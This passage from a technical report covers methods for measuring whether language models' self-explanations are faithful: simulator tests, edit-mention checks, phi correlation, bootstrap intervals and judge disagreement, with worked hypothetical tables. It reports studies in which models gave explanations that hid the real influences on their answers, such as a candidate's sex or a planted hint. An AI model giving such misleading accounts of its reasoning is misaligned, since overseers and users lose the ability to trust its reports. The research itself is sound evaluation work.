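One pair of cases is an example from the remaining tenth. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5's pointed to low pay and a junior post for someone of her age and education. The changed record gave her a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators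 got both answers right when given each model's own explanation and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

The remaining advantage, from which Mayne and colleagues infer privileged self-knowledge, is weaker evidence than it appears. The replacement texts were other models' explanations of their own answers, not the target's, and those models had not been given examples of the target's behaviour. A separate explainer given a few hundred of the target's decisions might do as well as the target, or better.

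A model could also have this advantage without observing its own reasoning. A loan officer who has forgotten why she rejected an application and has to invent a reason will still draw on what she tends to care about, so her reason will predict her next decision better than a colleague's would. A language model could gain the advantage in the same way, by generating a new justification from the same tendencies that shaped its answer. In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that models may instead have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

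Access to written reasoning could also help, since a model that reasons before answering can use that text when it explains its answer. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models don't reason first and still had one, though it was the smallest, at 1.7 points.

### Why similar studies find different gains

Two other 2026 studies used the same basic procedure and got very different numbers. The table gives the unnormalised change in accuracy in percentage points.

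| Study | Changed input | Simulator | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | A similar real record | Five language models | +4 to +11 |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | An altered yes-or-no question | GPT-3.5, which could decline to guess | About +30 |
| Same study | Same | GPT-4.1, which could decline to guess | About +15 |
| Same study | Same | 28 people, who had to guess | +2 |
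| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Another question about the same passage | GPT-5 mini | +18 to +24 for reasoning written before the answer, +3 to +4 for explanations written after it |

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* counts a refusal to guess as a wrong answer, so most of the large accuracy gains it reports from explanations come from more frequent guessing. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With GPT-4's reasoning, it guessed in 91% of cases, up from 57% without it, and its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. Its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 84% to 88%.

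The human participants had no such option, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This is a normalised gain of about 5%, or 14 extra correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. However, their average confidence that they understood the model rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

The simulator in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* seems to have had too little information. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The "changed input" is a second question, chosen at random from those written about the same passage, so it may be unrelated to the reasons for the first answer. The prompts printed in the paper also leave out the passage, so a simulator given those prompts must guess the answer from general knowledge unless the explanation quotes something useful.

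One of the paper's examples fits this account. For a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, the simulator first predicted the answer 1890. Given the target's reasoning, which supplied the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly predicted that the target would find no answer. A control in the study is also consistent with this account. A randomly chosen sentence, presented as the evidence that Llama 3 had relied on, raised the simulator's exact matches by 4.5 points, while Llama 3's own after-the-fact explanations raised them by 3.2.

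The study also used one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when a simulator predicted Llama 3's answers, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the two other target models. Those models' own reasoning added an average of 20.3 points, so Llama 3's reasoning was about nine-tenths as useful for predicting them. Mayne and colleagues found a similar result with different models and a different task.

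Missing information would also explain why the studies disagree about chains of thought. In the Wikipedia study, reasoning written before the answer was far more useful than explanations written afterwards, probably because it quoted more of the passage. With yes-or-no questions, the two were about equally useful. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' finished explanations were more useful than their raw reasoning. The simulators in that study already had the full record, and the raw reasoning was more than five times as long as the explanations, so the useful part may have been harder to find.

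The studies differ on which mistake explanations correct. Explanations made simulators more likely to repeat the target's original answer in the 18-model study, but generally less likely to with the yes-or-no questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also looked separately at cases where the original answer was wrong according to the gold label. With GPT-4's after-the-fact explanations and follow-up questions written by GPT-4, the stronger simulator repeated the original answer 8 points less often overall, and 30 points less often when that answer was wrong. When the same simulator read such explanations from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.3, how often it repeated wrong answers changed by at most 4 points. Repeating the original answer less often is useful only if the target's answer actually changed.

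### Checking whether the explanation mentions the edit

A simulator's own knowledge and biases can affect the test result. The kind of insertion test that Parcalabescu and Frank criticised doesn't require a simulator. It checks whether the explanation mentions an edit that changed the output.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues introduced this approach in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They trained small language models to answer questions and explain their answers, and a separate model, the editor, to find short insertions that would change those answers. In one example, a model had to compare a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral", meaning that the description neither confirmed nor contradicted the sentence. When the editor changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model's answer changed to "contradiction",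 but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person". This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention the colour.

Atanasova and colleagues used both this editor and random insertions, and changed the prediction for 57% to 67% of inputs. Between 49% and 88% of the resulting explanations didn't mention any inserted word, depending on the dataset and model design. They read 800 explanations to check whether the models were paraphrasing the insertions and found no paraphrases.

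The test is easy to run and its failures are easy to understand, but Atanasova and colleagues are right that it isn't a complete measure of faithfulness. An insertion may shift the model's attention to another part of the sentence, and an explanation that correctly cites that part might fail the test. The larger problem is that the test uses only edits that changed the output, so an explanation that repeated the entire input would always pass.

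A test like this also needs enough edits that change the model's answer. A well-known version adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and checks whether the model's explanation acknowledges the hint's influence. Mayne and colleagues point out that recent frontier models rarely follow such hints, and that Anthropic stopped using the measure with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model ignores the hint, its explanation has no influence to acknowledge, so the test provides no evidence about whether its other explanations are faithful.

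### Editing whole concepts

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edit meaningful parts of a question, such as the ages of two job candidates, and include edits that make no difference. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. They then swapped only the candidates' sexes, so the woman had the age and skills previously given to the man. GPT-3.5 still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills and never mentioned sex.

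They calculate two numbers for each concept. The first is its *causal effect*, which is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes:

effect = average over the alternative values of *D*(answers after the edit ‖ answers before it),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if they are identical. In the nursing example, the share of runs choosing candidate A went from 26% to 70%, so *D* = 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. The second number is how often the explanations present the concept as a reason, which for sex was 0%. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all of its concepts.

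This shows both how often the explanations mislead and what they leave out. Matton and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet omitted the influence of social bias and safety measures on some answers.

However, the correlation can be high even when explanations rarely mention the concepts that matter most. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the explanations mention them 10%, 5% and 0% of the time. The correlation is 1, but 90% of the explanations leave out the most important concept. An evaluator should therefore report the mention rates too.

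Changing one concept at a time can also produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to medical records, one edit produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Their own method avoids this by pairing real records, but the records in a pair can differ in more than one way. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its income prediction when a white woman who had never married was replaced by a black woman who was divorced. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it had clearly left something out, but the pair can't show which of the two mattered.

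### Agreement and the phi correlation

Including edits that don't change the target's output brings back the problem of unequal groups. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits change the output, and the explanations mention 5 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit changed the output | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Edit did not change the output | 10 | 940 | 950 |
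| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

An explanation agrees with the model's behaviour if it mentions an edit that mattered or omits one that didn't. The explanations agree in 5 + 940 = 945 of the 1,000 cases, or 94.5%, even though they omit 90% of the edits that mattered. An explainer that never mentioned any edit would agree slightly more often, at 95%.

The *phi correlation* is much harder to fool. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether an edit changed the output and whether the explanation mentioned it. It equals 1 if the explanations mention exactly the edits that mattered, and 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence. If *a* and *b* are the counts in the top row of the table and *c* and *d* are those in the second row,

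phi = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

In the example, this is (5 × 940 − 45 × 10) / √(50 × 950 × 15 × 985) ≈ 0.16. The explanations mention influential edits more often than other edits (10% versus about 1%), but the relationship is weak. If an explainer never mentions an edit, the formula divides by zero, and evaluators usually record the result as 0.

### Training a model to mention what mattered

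Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used these ideas to train two models with eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They edited questions by adding either random words or hints about the answer, such as a teacher's opinion. They evaluated the models with phi, a correlation calculated over a whole set of cases. Because phi can't score a single explanation, they trained the models with a reward of 1 for each explanation that mentioned an influential edit or left out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise.

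Averaged over many cases, that reward is the agreement rate, so it has the same weakness. With the proportions in the example above, a model could average 0.95 by never mentioning an edit. Cheah and colleagues anticipated this and balanced their data so that half of the edits had changed the model's answer and half had not. On balanced data, a model that mentions every edit or none of them averages 0.5, and phi is zero in both cases. The average reward is then also a macro-average, because influential and uninfluential edits count equally.

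The balance may not last through training. According to the paper, the influence labels are fixed before training, using the untrained model's answers. As training changes the model, an edit that used to change its answer may stop doing so, and the model may then be rewarded for citing something that no longer affects its answer. Cheah and colleagues warn that part of the improvement could come from the model's answers shifting towards agreement with the old labels.

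With that reservation, the improvement was large. On random insertions, phi rose from around zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The paper also reports 0.66 and 0.61 for hints, but it prints the same figures for a different test, so the results for random insertions are safer to rely on. In that test, the researchers trained the models to say whether an edit had changed their answer. The models learned to do this fairly well but still didn't mention the edits in their explanations, so being able to detect an influence was not enough to make them disclose it.

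The models may have learned something narrow. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. Training also made the explanations shorter, especially those that mentioned no edit. The scoring counts only forms of the inserted word, so it would miss a paraphrase but count "the word 'secretly' made no difference" as a mention.

Balanced data also make the results look better than they would be in ordinary use, where few details change a prediction. On balanced data, a phi of 0.54 could mean that the model mentions 77% of influential edits and 23% of the others. If only 50 edits in 1,000 were influential, the same model would mention about 39 of them and 219 of the other 950. Phi would fall to 0.27, and only 15% of the edits it mentioned would have affected its answer.

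## Repeating runs and reporting the spread

A recovery accuracy of 30% on mismatched cases comes from one set of cases, one run of each model and one wording of each prompt. The figure would change if an evaluator repeated the experiment, and the size of the change would depend on which parts they repeated.

### What a rerun measures

Evaluators often run an experiment five times and report the standard deviation, which shows how far the results typically fall from their average. The standard deviation reflects only the factors that varied between the runs.

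| Source of variation | How to measure it | Does a standard deviation over five reruns include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases the evaluator drew | Resample the cases | No, if all runs use the same cases |
| The target's sampling | Run the target again | Only if each run includes new predictions |
| The explainer's sampling | Generate the explanations again | Only if each run includes new explanations |
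| The simulator's or judge's sampling | Score the same text again | Yes |
| Prompt wording | Try several wordings | No, unless the wording changes between runs |
| Training seed | Retrain the models from other starting points | No, unless each run includes retraining |
| Choice of judge or metric | Score the same texts with another one | No |

The sources of variation that a reported spread leaves out can be larger than the ones it includes. For example, retraining changed one of Hase and colleagues' LAS scores by more than ten points, and rerunning the finished models would not have revealed this.

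The effect of the choice of cases is easy to overlook because the cases stay the same in every run. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, put explanations into prompts as worked examples and measured how well four language models then answered questions. They ran each set-up five times. With explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy on ECQA was 79.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. But the test used only 310 questions, and with another 310 of the same kind, the average would typically move by between 1.1 and 2.3 points, depending on how much the four models agree on which questions are hard. The reported spread is accurate for reruns but several times too small for estimating how the method would do on new questions.

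### An interval for each group

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty from the choice of cases is a 95% confidence interval. If an evaluator drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For a recovery accuracy *q* measured on *n* cases, the interval extends on each side by about

1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*).

The second explainer in the earlier loan example recovered 95% of 900 matched predictions and 30% of 100 mismatched ones. The formula gives:

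- matched: 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 900), or ±1.4 points;
- mismatched: 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100), or ±9.0 points;
- overall: 1.96 × √(0.885 × 0.115 / 1,000), or ±2.0 points.

The mismatched figure could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%, even though the overall figure looks precise. The gap between the groups is 65 points, give or take 9, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the mismatched group, which is smaller. The macro-average is 62.5%, give or take 4.5 points.

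To estimate the mismatched result as precisely as the matched one, the evaluator would need about 4,000 mismatched cases, which means 40,000 applications if the classifier is right 90% of the time. It would take less work to run the classifier on 5,000 applications, which would produce about 500 errors, and then explain those errors and 500 of the correct predictions. The evaluator still scores only 1,000 explanations, but the interval for the mismatched group shrinks to ±4.0 points and the interval for the gap shrinks to ±4.4.

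The formula fails when a result is close to 0% or 100%. If an explainer recovers none of 100 mismatched predictions, the formula gives an interval of ±0, wrongly implying certainty that the explainer would never recover one. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to 3.7% for the same result.

### A stable total with unstable parts

Suppose the evaluator tries five wordings of the explainer's prompt on the same 1,000 applications.

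| Wording | Matched (900) | Mismatched (100) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 855 | 30 | 88.5% |
| B | 862 | 21 | 88.3% |
| C | 849 | 38 | 88.7% |
| D | 858 | 26 | 88.4% |
| E | 851 | 35 | 88.6% |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 points | 6.8 points | 0.2 points |

The wording nearly doubles the number of recovered errors, from 21 to 38, but the last column hardly changes. This is partly because the mismatched cases carry a tenth of the weight, so a swing of 17 points among them moves the total by only 1.7. The changes in the two groups also largely cancel out, because a wording that makes the explainer argue more readily for the correct answer helps it where the classifier was right and hurts it where the classifier was wrong.

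### Repeated runs are not new cases

If the evaluator scores 100 mismatched cases 30 times each, it produces 3,000 scores. Putting *n* = 3,000 into the formula would give an interval of ±1.6 points, which is usually far too narrow. Suppose 30 of the cases succeed on every run and the other 70 never do. The extra runs then provide no information about other applicants, and the correct interval is still ±9 points.

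Most real data fall somewhere in between. With *R* runs of each of *n* cases, the variance of the average result is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nR*),

where *B* is the variance between cases in how often they succeed, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs reduce only the second term. If *B* and *W* are equal in this example, the interval is ±9.0 points with one run, ±7.0 with five and ±6.5 with thirty. Even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce it to ±6.4.

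In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) calculated their metrics 30 times, an unusually large number, to avoid relying on one unusually good or bad explanation. Their system predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and a language model then explains the prediction using SHAP values, clinical notes and medical reference material. A second language model judged the explanations' faithfulness, giving a mean score of 0.761, with a standard deviation of 0.138 and a 95% interval of 0.712 to 0.811. A plain-text version of the SHAP values scored 0.753, which is too close to conclude that the judge found either more faithful.

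The standard deviation is useful because it shows that a single rating would have been unreliable. The interval is easier to misread because it describes the average over further reruns, not further patients. Chandrasekaran and colleagues held the patient data, SHAP values and retrieved evidence fixed while they regenerated the explanations. With 300 reruns, the interval would have shrunk to about ±0.016 even if no patients were added.

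The reruns also don't show why the ratings varied. The explanations included essentially the same features every time, so the variation must have come from the claims about those features, the wording, or the judge. Having the judge rate one explanation 30 times would show how much of the variation came from the judge.

### Resampling by case

An evaluator can get a more suitable interval by resampling whole cases, a method called the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 1,000 cases at random from the original 1,000, returning each one before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each case keeps all its runs, edited inputs and simulator answers. The evaluator then recalculates the result and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If one applicant submitted several applications, those should stay together too.

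A secondary result from Mayne and colleagues shows why this matters. They used a clustered bootstrap for their main results, but gpt-oss-20b's 18.2% false-alarm rate with explanations has an interval of only 18.0% to 18.5%. That is about the width to expect if all 122,205 predictions were independent. However, the predictions concerned 18 target models' answers to the same 7,000 pairs of questions, and a question that misleads the simulator about one model may mislead it about others. The interval would be about ±0.9 points if the models' answers were completely alike, so the right width is somewhere between the two.

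### Comparing two explainers on the same cases

Two explainers should explain the same predictions, so that a difference in their scores can't come from one having easier cases. This also makes the comparison more precise.

| | B recovers it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recovers it | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| A does not | 13 | 57 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two explainers were tested on the same 100 cases, and their results differ on 16. B does better on 13 of those, and the interval for its 10-point lead is ±7.6 points. The 84 identical results don't show which explainer is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 16. A fair coin flipped 16 times would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 about 2% of the time. If the explainers had been tested on separate sets of 100 cases, the interval would be ±13 points and the difference could easily be chance.

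The evaluator should make this comparison separately in each group. If B recovered 10 more of the classifier's errors but 20 fewer of its correct predictions, an overall test would favour A. The same method works for comparing a simulator's answers with and without explanations.

### When the target changes its answer

When the target is a language model, a case can be matched in one run and mismatched in the next.

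Suppose a language model answers 1,000 two-option questions. It gets the same 840 right and the same 60 wrong every time, and it gets each of the other 100 right in 60% of runs. A typical run has 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, but some questions switch groups between runs. Typically, 24 of the 100 wrong answers become right in the next run, and 24 right answers become wrong. About a quarter of the mismatched group therefore changes between runs, compared with less than 3% of the matched group.

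If the evaluator groups and scores the cases by one run but takes the explanations from another, perfectly faithful explanations would score 97% on matched cases and 76% on mismatched ones, a 21-point gap caused entirely by poor record-keeping.

An evaluator can avoid this by storing one prediction for each case and repeating only the explanation and scoring, so that the groups stay the same in every run. This method suits a decision already made, such as a loan rejection, because the applicant wants to know about that decision and not about what the model might have predicted in another run.

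To describe the target's behaviour in general, the evaluator can instead collect a new prediction and explanation in every run and score each explanation against the prediction from the same run. A question the target got wrong in four of ten runs then contributes four results to the mismatched group and six to the matched one. When resampling, the evaluator keeps all ten of the question's results together.

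Dropping the unstable questions would be simpler, but in this example it would remove 40% of the mismatched cases and only 7% of the matched ones. Changing the prompt's wording can also move cases between groups. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate, so the evaluator should report the group sizes for each wording of the target's prompt.

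### The ceiling on a simulator

An inconsistent target also limits how well anyone can predict it. An ideal simulator would always predict the target's most common answer to each question. For the language model above, it would be right 96% of the time overall, scoring 100% on the matched group but only 60% on the mismatched group, because the 40 mistakes the model makes only occasionally are never its usual answers. A simulator that scored 55% on mismatched cases would therefore be close to the best possible score for that group, but a reader who saw only the overall ceiling of 96% would think it had done badly.

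The ceiling applies when the simulator has to predict a run that the explanation does not describe, such as one on a changed input. In a recovery test, the explanation can convey which answer the target gave in the run it describes, so a perfect score is still possible.

Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two target models by having each model answer all the changed questions many times. The table gives the ceiling as a normalised simulatability gain, which is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that explanations provide.

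| Target | Measured gain | Highest possible gain | Share of remaining errors due to inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | About 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | About 14% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For Qwen, explanations left 64.4% of the possible improvement unachieved, and 22.2% was out of reach for any simulator, which is about a third of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the unfaithfulness they measured has another cause. The figures for both models support this, although a third is a large share to leave out of a report. The study gives no separate ceilings for right and wrong answers, and the example above suggests that they could differ a lot.

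Mayne and colleagues add that a perfectly faithful explanation would mention the target's uncertainty, and that they never saw an explanation that did. When the target is uncertain, "I lean towards yes, but could easily have said no" would be more accurate than a confident argument for "yes", and a simulator could use it to judge how confident to be.

An evaluator needs more than two or three runs per question to estimate the ceiling. In a small sample, the most common answer tends to make up a larger share of the answers than it would over many runs, so the estimate tends to be too high, and with a single run it is always 100%.

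### Does randomness undermine the tests?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that standard faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because language models are not deterministic. Many tests rely on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption lets evaluators draw conclusions about a model's reasoning from its outputs. But if a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, a different output need not mean different reasoning. Its explanations can also vary between runs. Sensitivity to small changes in wording causes a similar problem.

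The argument is good against tests that treat a single changed answer as proof, but weaker against tests that measure how often answers change, because an evaluator can measure the background rate and allow for it. If an edit changes the target's answer in 30% of cases, and rerunning the original inputs changes 12% of answers, randomness could account for up to 12 of the 30 points, and the edit must account for the rest. A harmless edit, such as an extra space or a different greeting, provides a similar check on sensitivity to wording. Matton and colleagues already used rates of this kind in their nursing example.

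The estimated ceilings also suggest that randomness is a limited problem for at least two models. A test of prompt wording on Qwen 3 32B suggests the same. Mayne and colleagues introduced the task in three ways, for example by asking the model to act as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist. The gains on three datasets were 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, each with an interval of about ±3.5 points. This was a mild test because only the model's described role changed. The study also did not report whether the wording affected right and wrong answers equally.

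Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves ask evaluators to account for randomness and not to rely on single runs. This is sensible, and evaluators can do it while keeping the tests. Their argument is weaker when the target is a conventional classifier, because then only the explainer and the simulator or judge can vary between runs.

### Judges and metrics that disagree

Changing the judge can change a result much more than repeating the run. For example, in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models exam questions with planted hints and kept the 10,276 cases where a model had switched to the hinted answer. Three automatic judges then decided whether the reasoning written before the answer, not an explanation written afterwards, acknowledged the hint.

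| Judge | Reasoning judged faithful |
|---|---|
| A search for 38 text patterns | 74.4% |
| The same search, with three language models voting on the cases it missed | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% |

The intervals for the last two results extend less than a point either way, so the choice of cases can't explain the 12.9-point difference between them. The two judges disagreed on 27% of cases, which is more than that difference suggests. The voting system accepted 2,046 cases that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted 722 that the voting system rejected.

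Much of the disagreement was about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model might write that a professor suggested B, then work through the chemistry and say that this also leads to B. The text search counts this response as faithful because the response mentions the professor. Claude tended to reject such cases because the reasoning presented the hint as incidental. On hints of this kind, the voting system accepted 97.3% of cases and Claude accepted 53.9%. Claude accepted only two cases that the voting system had rejected.

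Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's seems closer to the usual definition of faithfulness, since the model had changed its answer to match the hint but the text gave the chemistry as the reason. The choice of reading affects how the models rank. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B came first according to the voting system and seventh according to Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

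The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, so all 10,276 cases are mismatched when the gold label is the reference. The study shows how much judges can disagree about wrong answers, but it has no matched cases for comparison.

Metrics that don't depend on a judge's opinion can also give conflicting results. Dhaini and colleagues compared two such metrics on the same self-explanations. One averages three checks, including whether the model still gives the same answer after important words are removed. The other rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and counts the original as faithful if the model then switches to that answer. On ECQA, one metric rated the explanation faithful and the other rated it unfaithful in 48.3% of cases, averaged over four models.

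Part of this may come from how the study turned the first metric, a score between 0 and 1, into a yes-or-no verdict. Dhaini and colleagues classed an explanation as faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. This should select about a quarter of the explanations, but many seem to have tied at the cut-off. For Llama 3.3 70B, 42% passed the first metric and failed the second, so at least 42% passed the first. A different cut-off would have produced a different rate of disagreement, so a report should include the cut-off and show how the results change when it moves.

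Rankings may vary less between simulators than scores do. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when Gemini 3 Flash was the simulator and by 11.9 when Qwen 3 32B was. But the five simulators ranked the 18 targets in a similar order, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. It is therefore reasonable to compare targets using an average over several simulators, but the report should also give the range.

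### A judge that knows the right answer

A judge may make different mistakes in the two groups, for example if it knows the correct answer when deciding whether an explanation accurately describes the target's reasoning. When the target is right, an invented explanation can look sound because it leads to the correct answer, so the judge may accept it. When the target is wrong, a faithful explanation has to describe faulty reasoning, and the judge may reject it because of the fault.

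These mistakes can create a gap. In this example, 60% of explanations are faithful in both groups.

| | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations that the judge accepts | 95% | 75% |
| Unfaithful explanations that the judge accepts | 30% | 10% |
| All explanations that the judge accepts | 69% | 49% |

The matched figure is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30% = 69%, and the mismatched figure is calculated the same way. The report would show a 20-point gap even though there is no real difference.

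Hiding the gold label doesn't solve the problem if the judge can work out the answer without the explanation. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people and two language models to name the species of an iris flower with the help of an explanation. They instructed the language models to rely solely on the explanation, but the prompt also contained the flower's measurements and the average measurements for each species, so a model could have classified the flower from those. The study included a baseline with no explanation, and Wang and colleagues concluded that language models could not yet replace human judges.

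The best check is to give the judge explanations whose faithfulness is already known. The evaluator can use a target with a known rule, such as a small decision tree, and write one faithful and one unfaithful explanation for each of a sample of its predictions, both right and wrong. The judge scores these without knowing that they are a test. The evaluator then calculates how often it accepts faithful explanations (*s*) and unfaithful ones (*f*) in each group. If it accepts a share *a* of the real explanations in a group, the estimated share that are faithful is

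(*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

This is (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.6 for the matched cases above and (0.49 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.6 for the mismatched ones, so the false gap disappears.

The test explanations limit how accurate the correction can be. With 50 of each kind in each group, an acceptance rate of 75% has an interval of ±12 points; with 200 of each kind, the interval is ±6. The judge may also find test explanations easier to assess than real ones, so it is worth having people check a sample of its verdicts, with equal numbers from each group.

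### A results table

The table below shows hypothetical results that a full report on the loan explainer might contain. The reference answer is the gold label, and the explainer did not see the classifier's predictions. The intervals show the uncertainty from the choice of cases, and the next three rows show how much the results depend on the prompt, the simulator and the target's consistency. For the last row, the evaluator wrote 200 faithful explanations for each group and measured how often the simulator named the right prediction from them.

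| | Matched | Mismatched | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Recovery accuracy with explanations | 95% ± 1.4 | 30% ± 9.0 | 88.5% ± 2.0 |
| Simulator's accuracy without explanations | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Change due to explanations, in points (paired) | −5 ± 1.4 | +30 ± 9.0 | −1.5 ± 1.7 |
| Standard deviation over five prompt wordings, in points | 0.6 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
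| Range over three simulators | 93% to 96% | 24% to 41% | 87.8% to 88.8% |
| Predictions unchanged when the classifier is rerun | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recovery accuracy on test explanations known to be faithful | 99% | 94% | – |

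## What a gap between the groups shows

In the results table above, the simulator recovered 95% of the loan classifier's right predictions but only 30% of its wrong ones. This gap could arise if the explainer justifies the answer it would predict itself, which is usually the correct one. It could also arise because wrong predictions tend to involve harder applications, because some of the gold labels are mistaken, or because a judge may be stricter about explanations of wrong answers. An evaluator should check each of these other causes before attributing the gap to the explainer.

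### Checking the rival causes

If the explainer's expectations cause the gap, its score should depend on whether its blind answer agrees with the prediction, not on whether the prediction is right. In the earlier cross-table, the explainer's blind answers shared 30 of the classifier's 100 errors and avoided the other 70. An explainer that follows its expectations should do well on the 30 and badly on the 70. If hard applications cause the gap, it should do badly on both groups, since both models got the 30 wrong.

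This check works best when the explainer has seen the prediction and the evaluator scores the explainer's reasons. An explainer that hasn't seen the prediction will automatically reproduce a shared mistake. With only 30 cases, the confidence interval can be as wide as ±18 points.

Suppose a check of the stated reasons finds that 87% of explanations are faithful when the classifier is right and 69% when it is wrong. To test whether the difficulty of the cases explains this gap, the evaluator can compare right and wrong predictions that the classifier made with similar confidence.

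| Classifier's confidence | Faithful when right | Faithful when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 720 of 800 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Low | 60 of 100 (60%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| All | 780 of 900 (87%) | 69 of 100 (69%) |

The 18-point gap disappears within each row. Explanations of wrong predictions score lower overall only because most of those predictions were borderline. If the target is a language model, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer can serve as its confidence.

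However, cases that the classifier predicts with similar confidence may not be equally difficult for a person. The classifier may have high confidence in its prediction for the applicant who left the telephone box blank, while a person would find her case puzzling. It is safer to hold the input fixed and vary the prediction, for example by using two classifiers that give different predictions for the same applicant.

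Wrong gold labels are more likely to hide a gap than to create one. In the earlier example, about 18 of the 100 apparent errors were correct predictions. If the explainer recovers 95% of those, as it does for other correct predictions, they account for 17 of its 30 successes. That leaves 13 successes on 82 genuine errors, or 16%, and the gap grows from 65 points to 79. Wrong labels could widen a gap if the mislabelled cases were also unusually hard to explain. Researchers can check by having people relabel the mismatched cases and then recalculating the gap.

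To check whether the judge is biased, the evaluator can test it on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. The evaluator can also show the judge the same explanation twice, once with a note that the prediction was right and once with a note that it was wrong. Since the explanation's faithfulness is the same both times, any consistent change in the verdict comes from the judge. The evaluator should also repeat the test without changing the note, to see how often the verdict changes by chance.

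### Words that support or contradict a prediction

Patil found a gap in all three of the datasets described earlier, using the gold label to divide DeepSeek-R1's predictions into matched and mismatched cases. The measure uses two outside classifiers, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM). Both give each word or two-word phrase a weight for each class and add up the weights. For each text, Patil took the five terms that counted most for a class and the five that counted most against it. The *coverage* is the share of those terms that appear in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

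The table gives the results for the classifier that fits the published intervals on each dataset. The group sizes are approximate, and differences are in percentage points.

| Dataset and classifier | Right / wrong predictions | Supporting terms covered, right / wrong | Difference (95% interval) | Contradicting terms covered, right / wrong | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology, logistic regression | 67,830 / 2,170 | 51.5% / 30.2% | 21.3 (14.3 to 28.0) | 12.0% / 21.1% | −9.0 (−17.5 to −1.3) |
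| AG News, SVM | 6,320 / 1,140 | 54.2% / 41.3% | 12.9 (11.4 to 14.4) | 15.7% / 29.4% | −13.6 (−15.2 to −12.1) |
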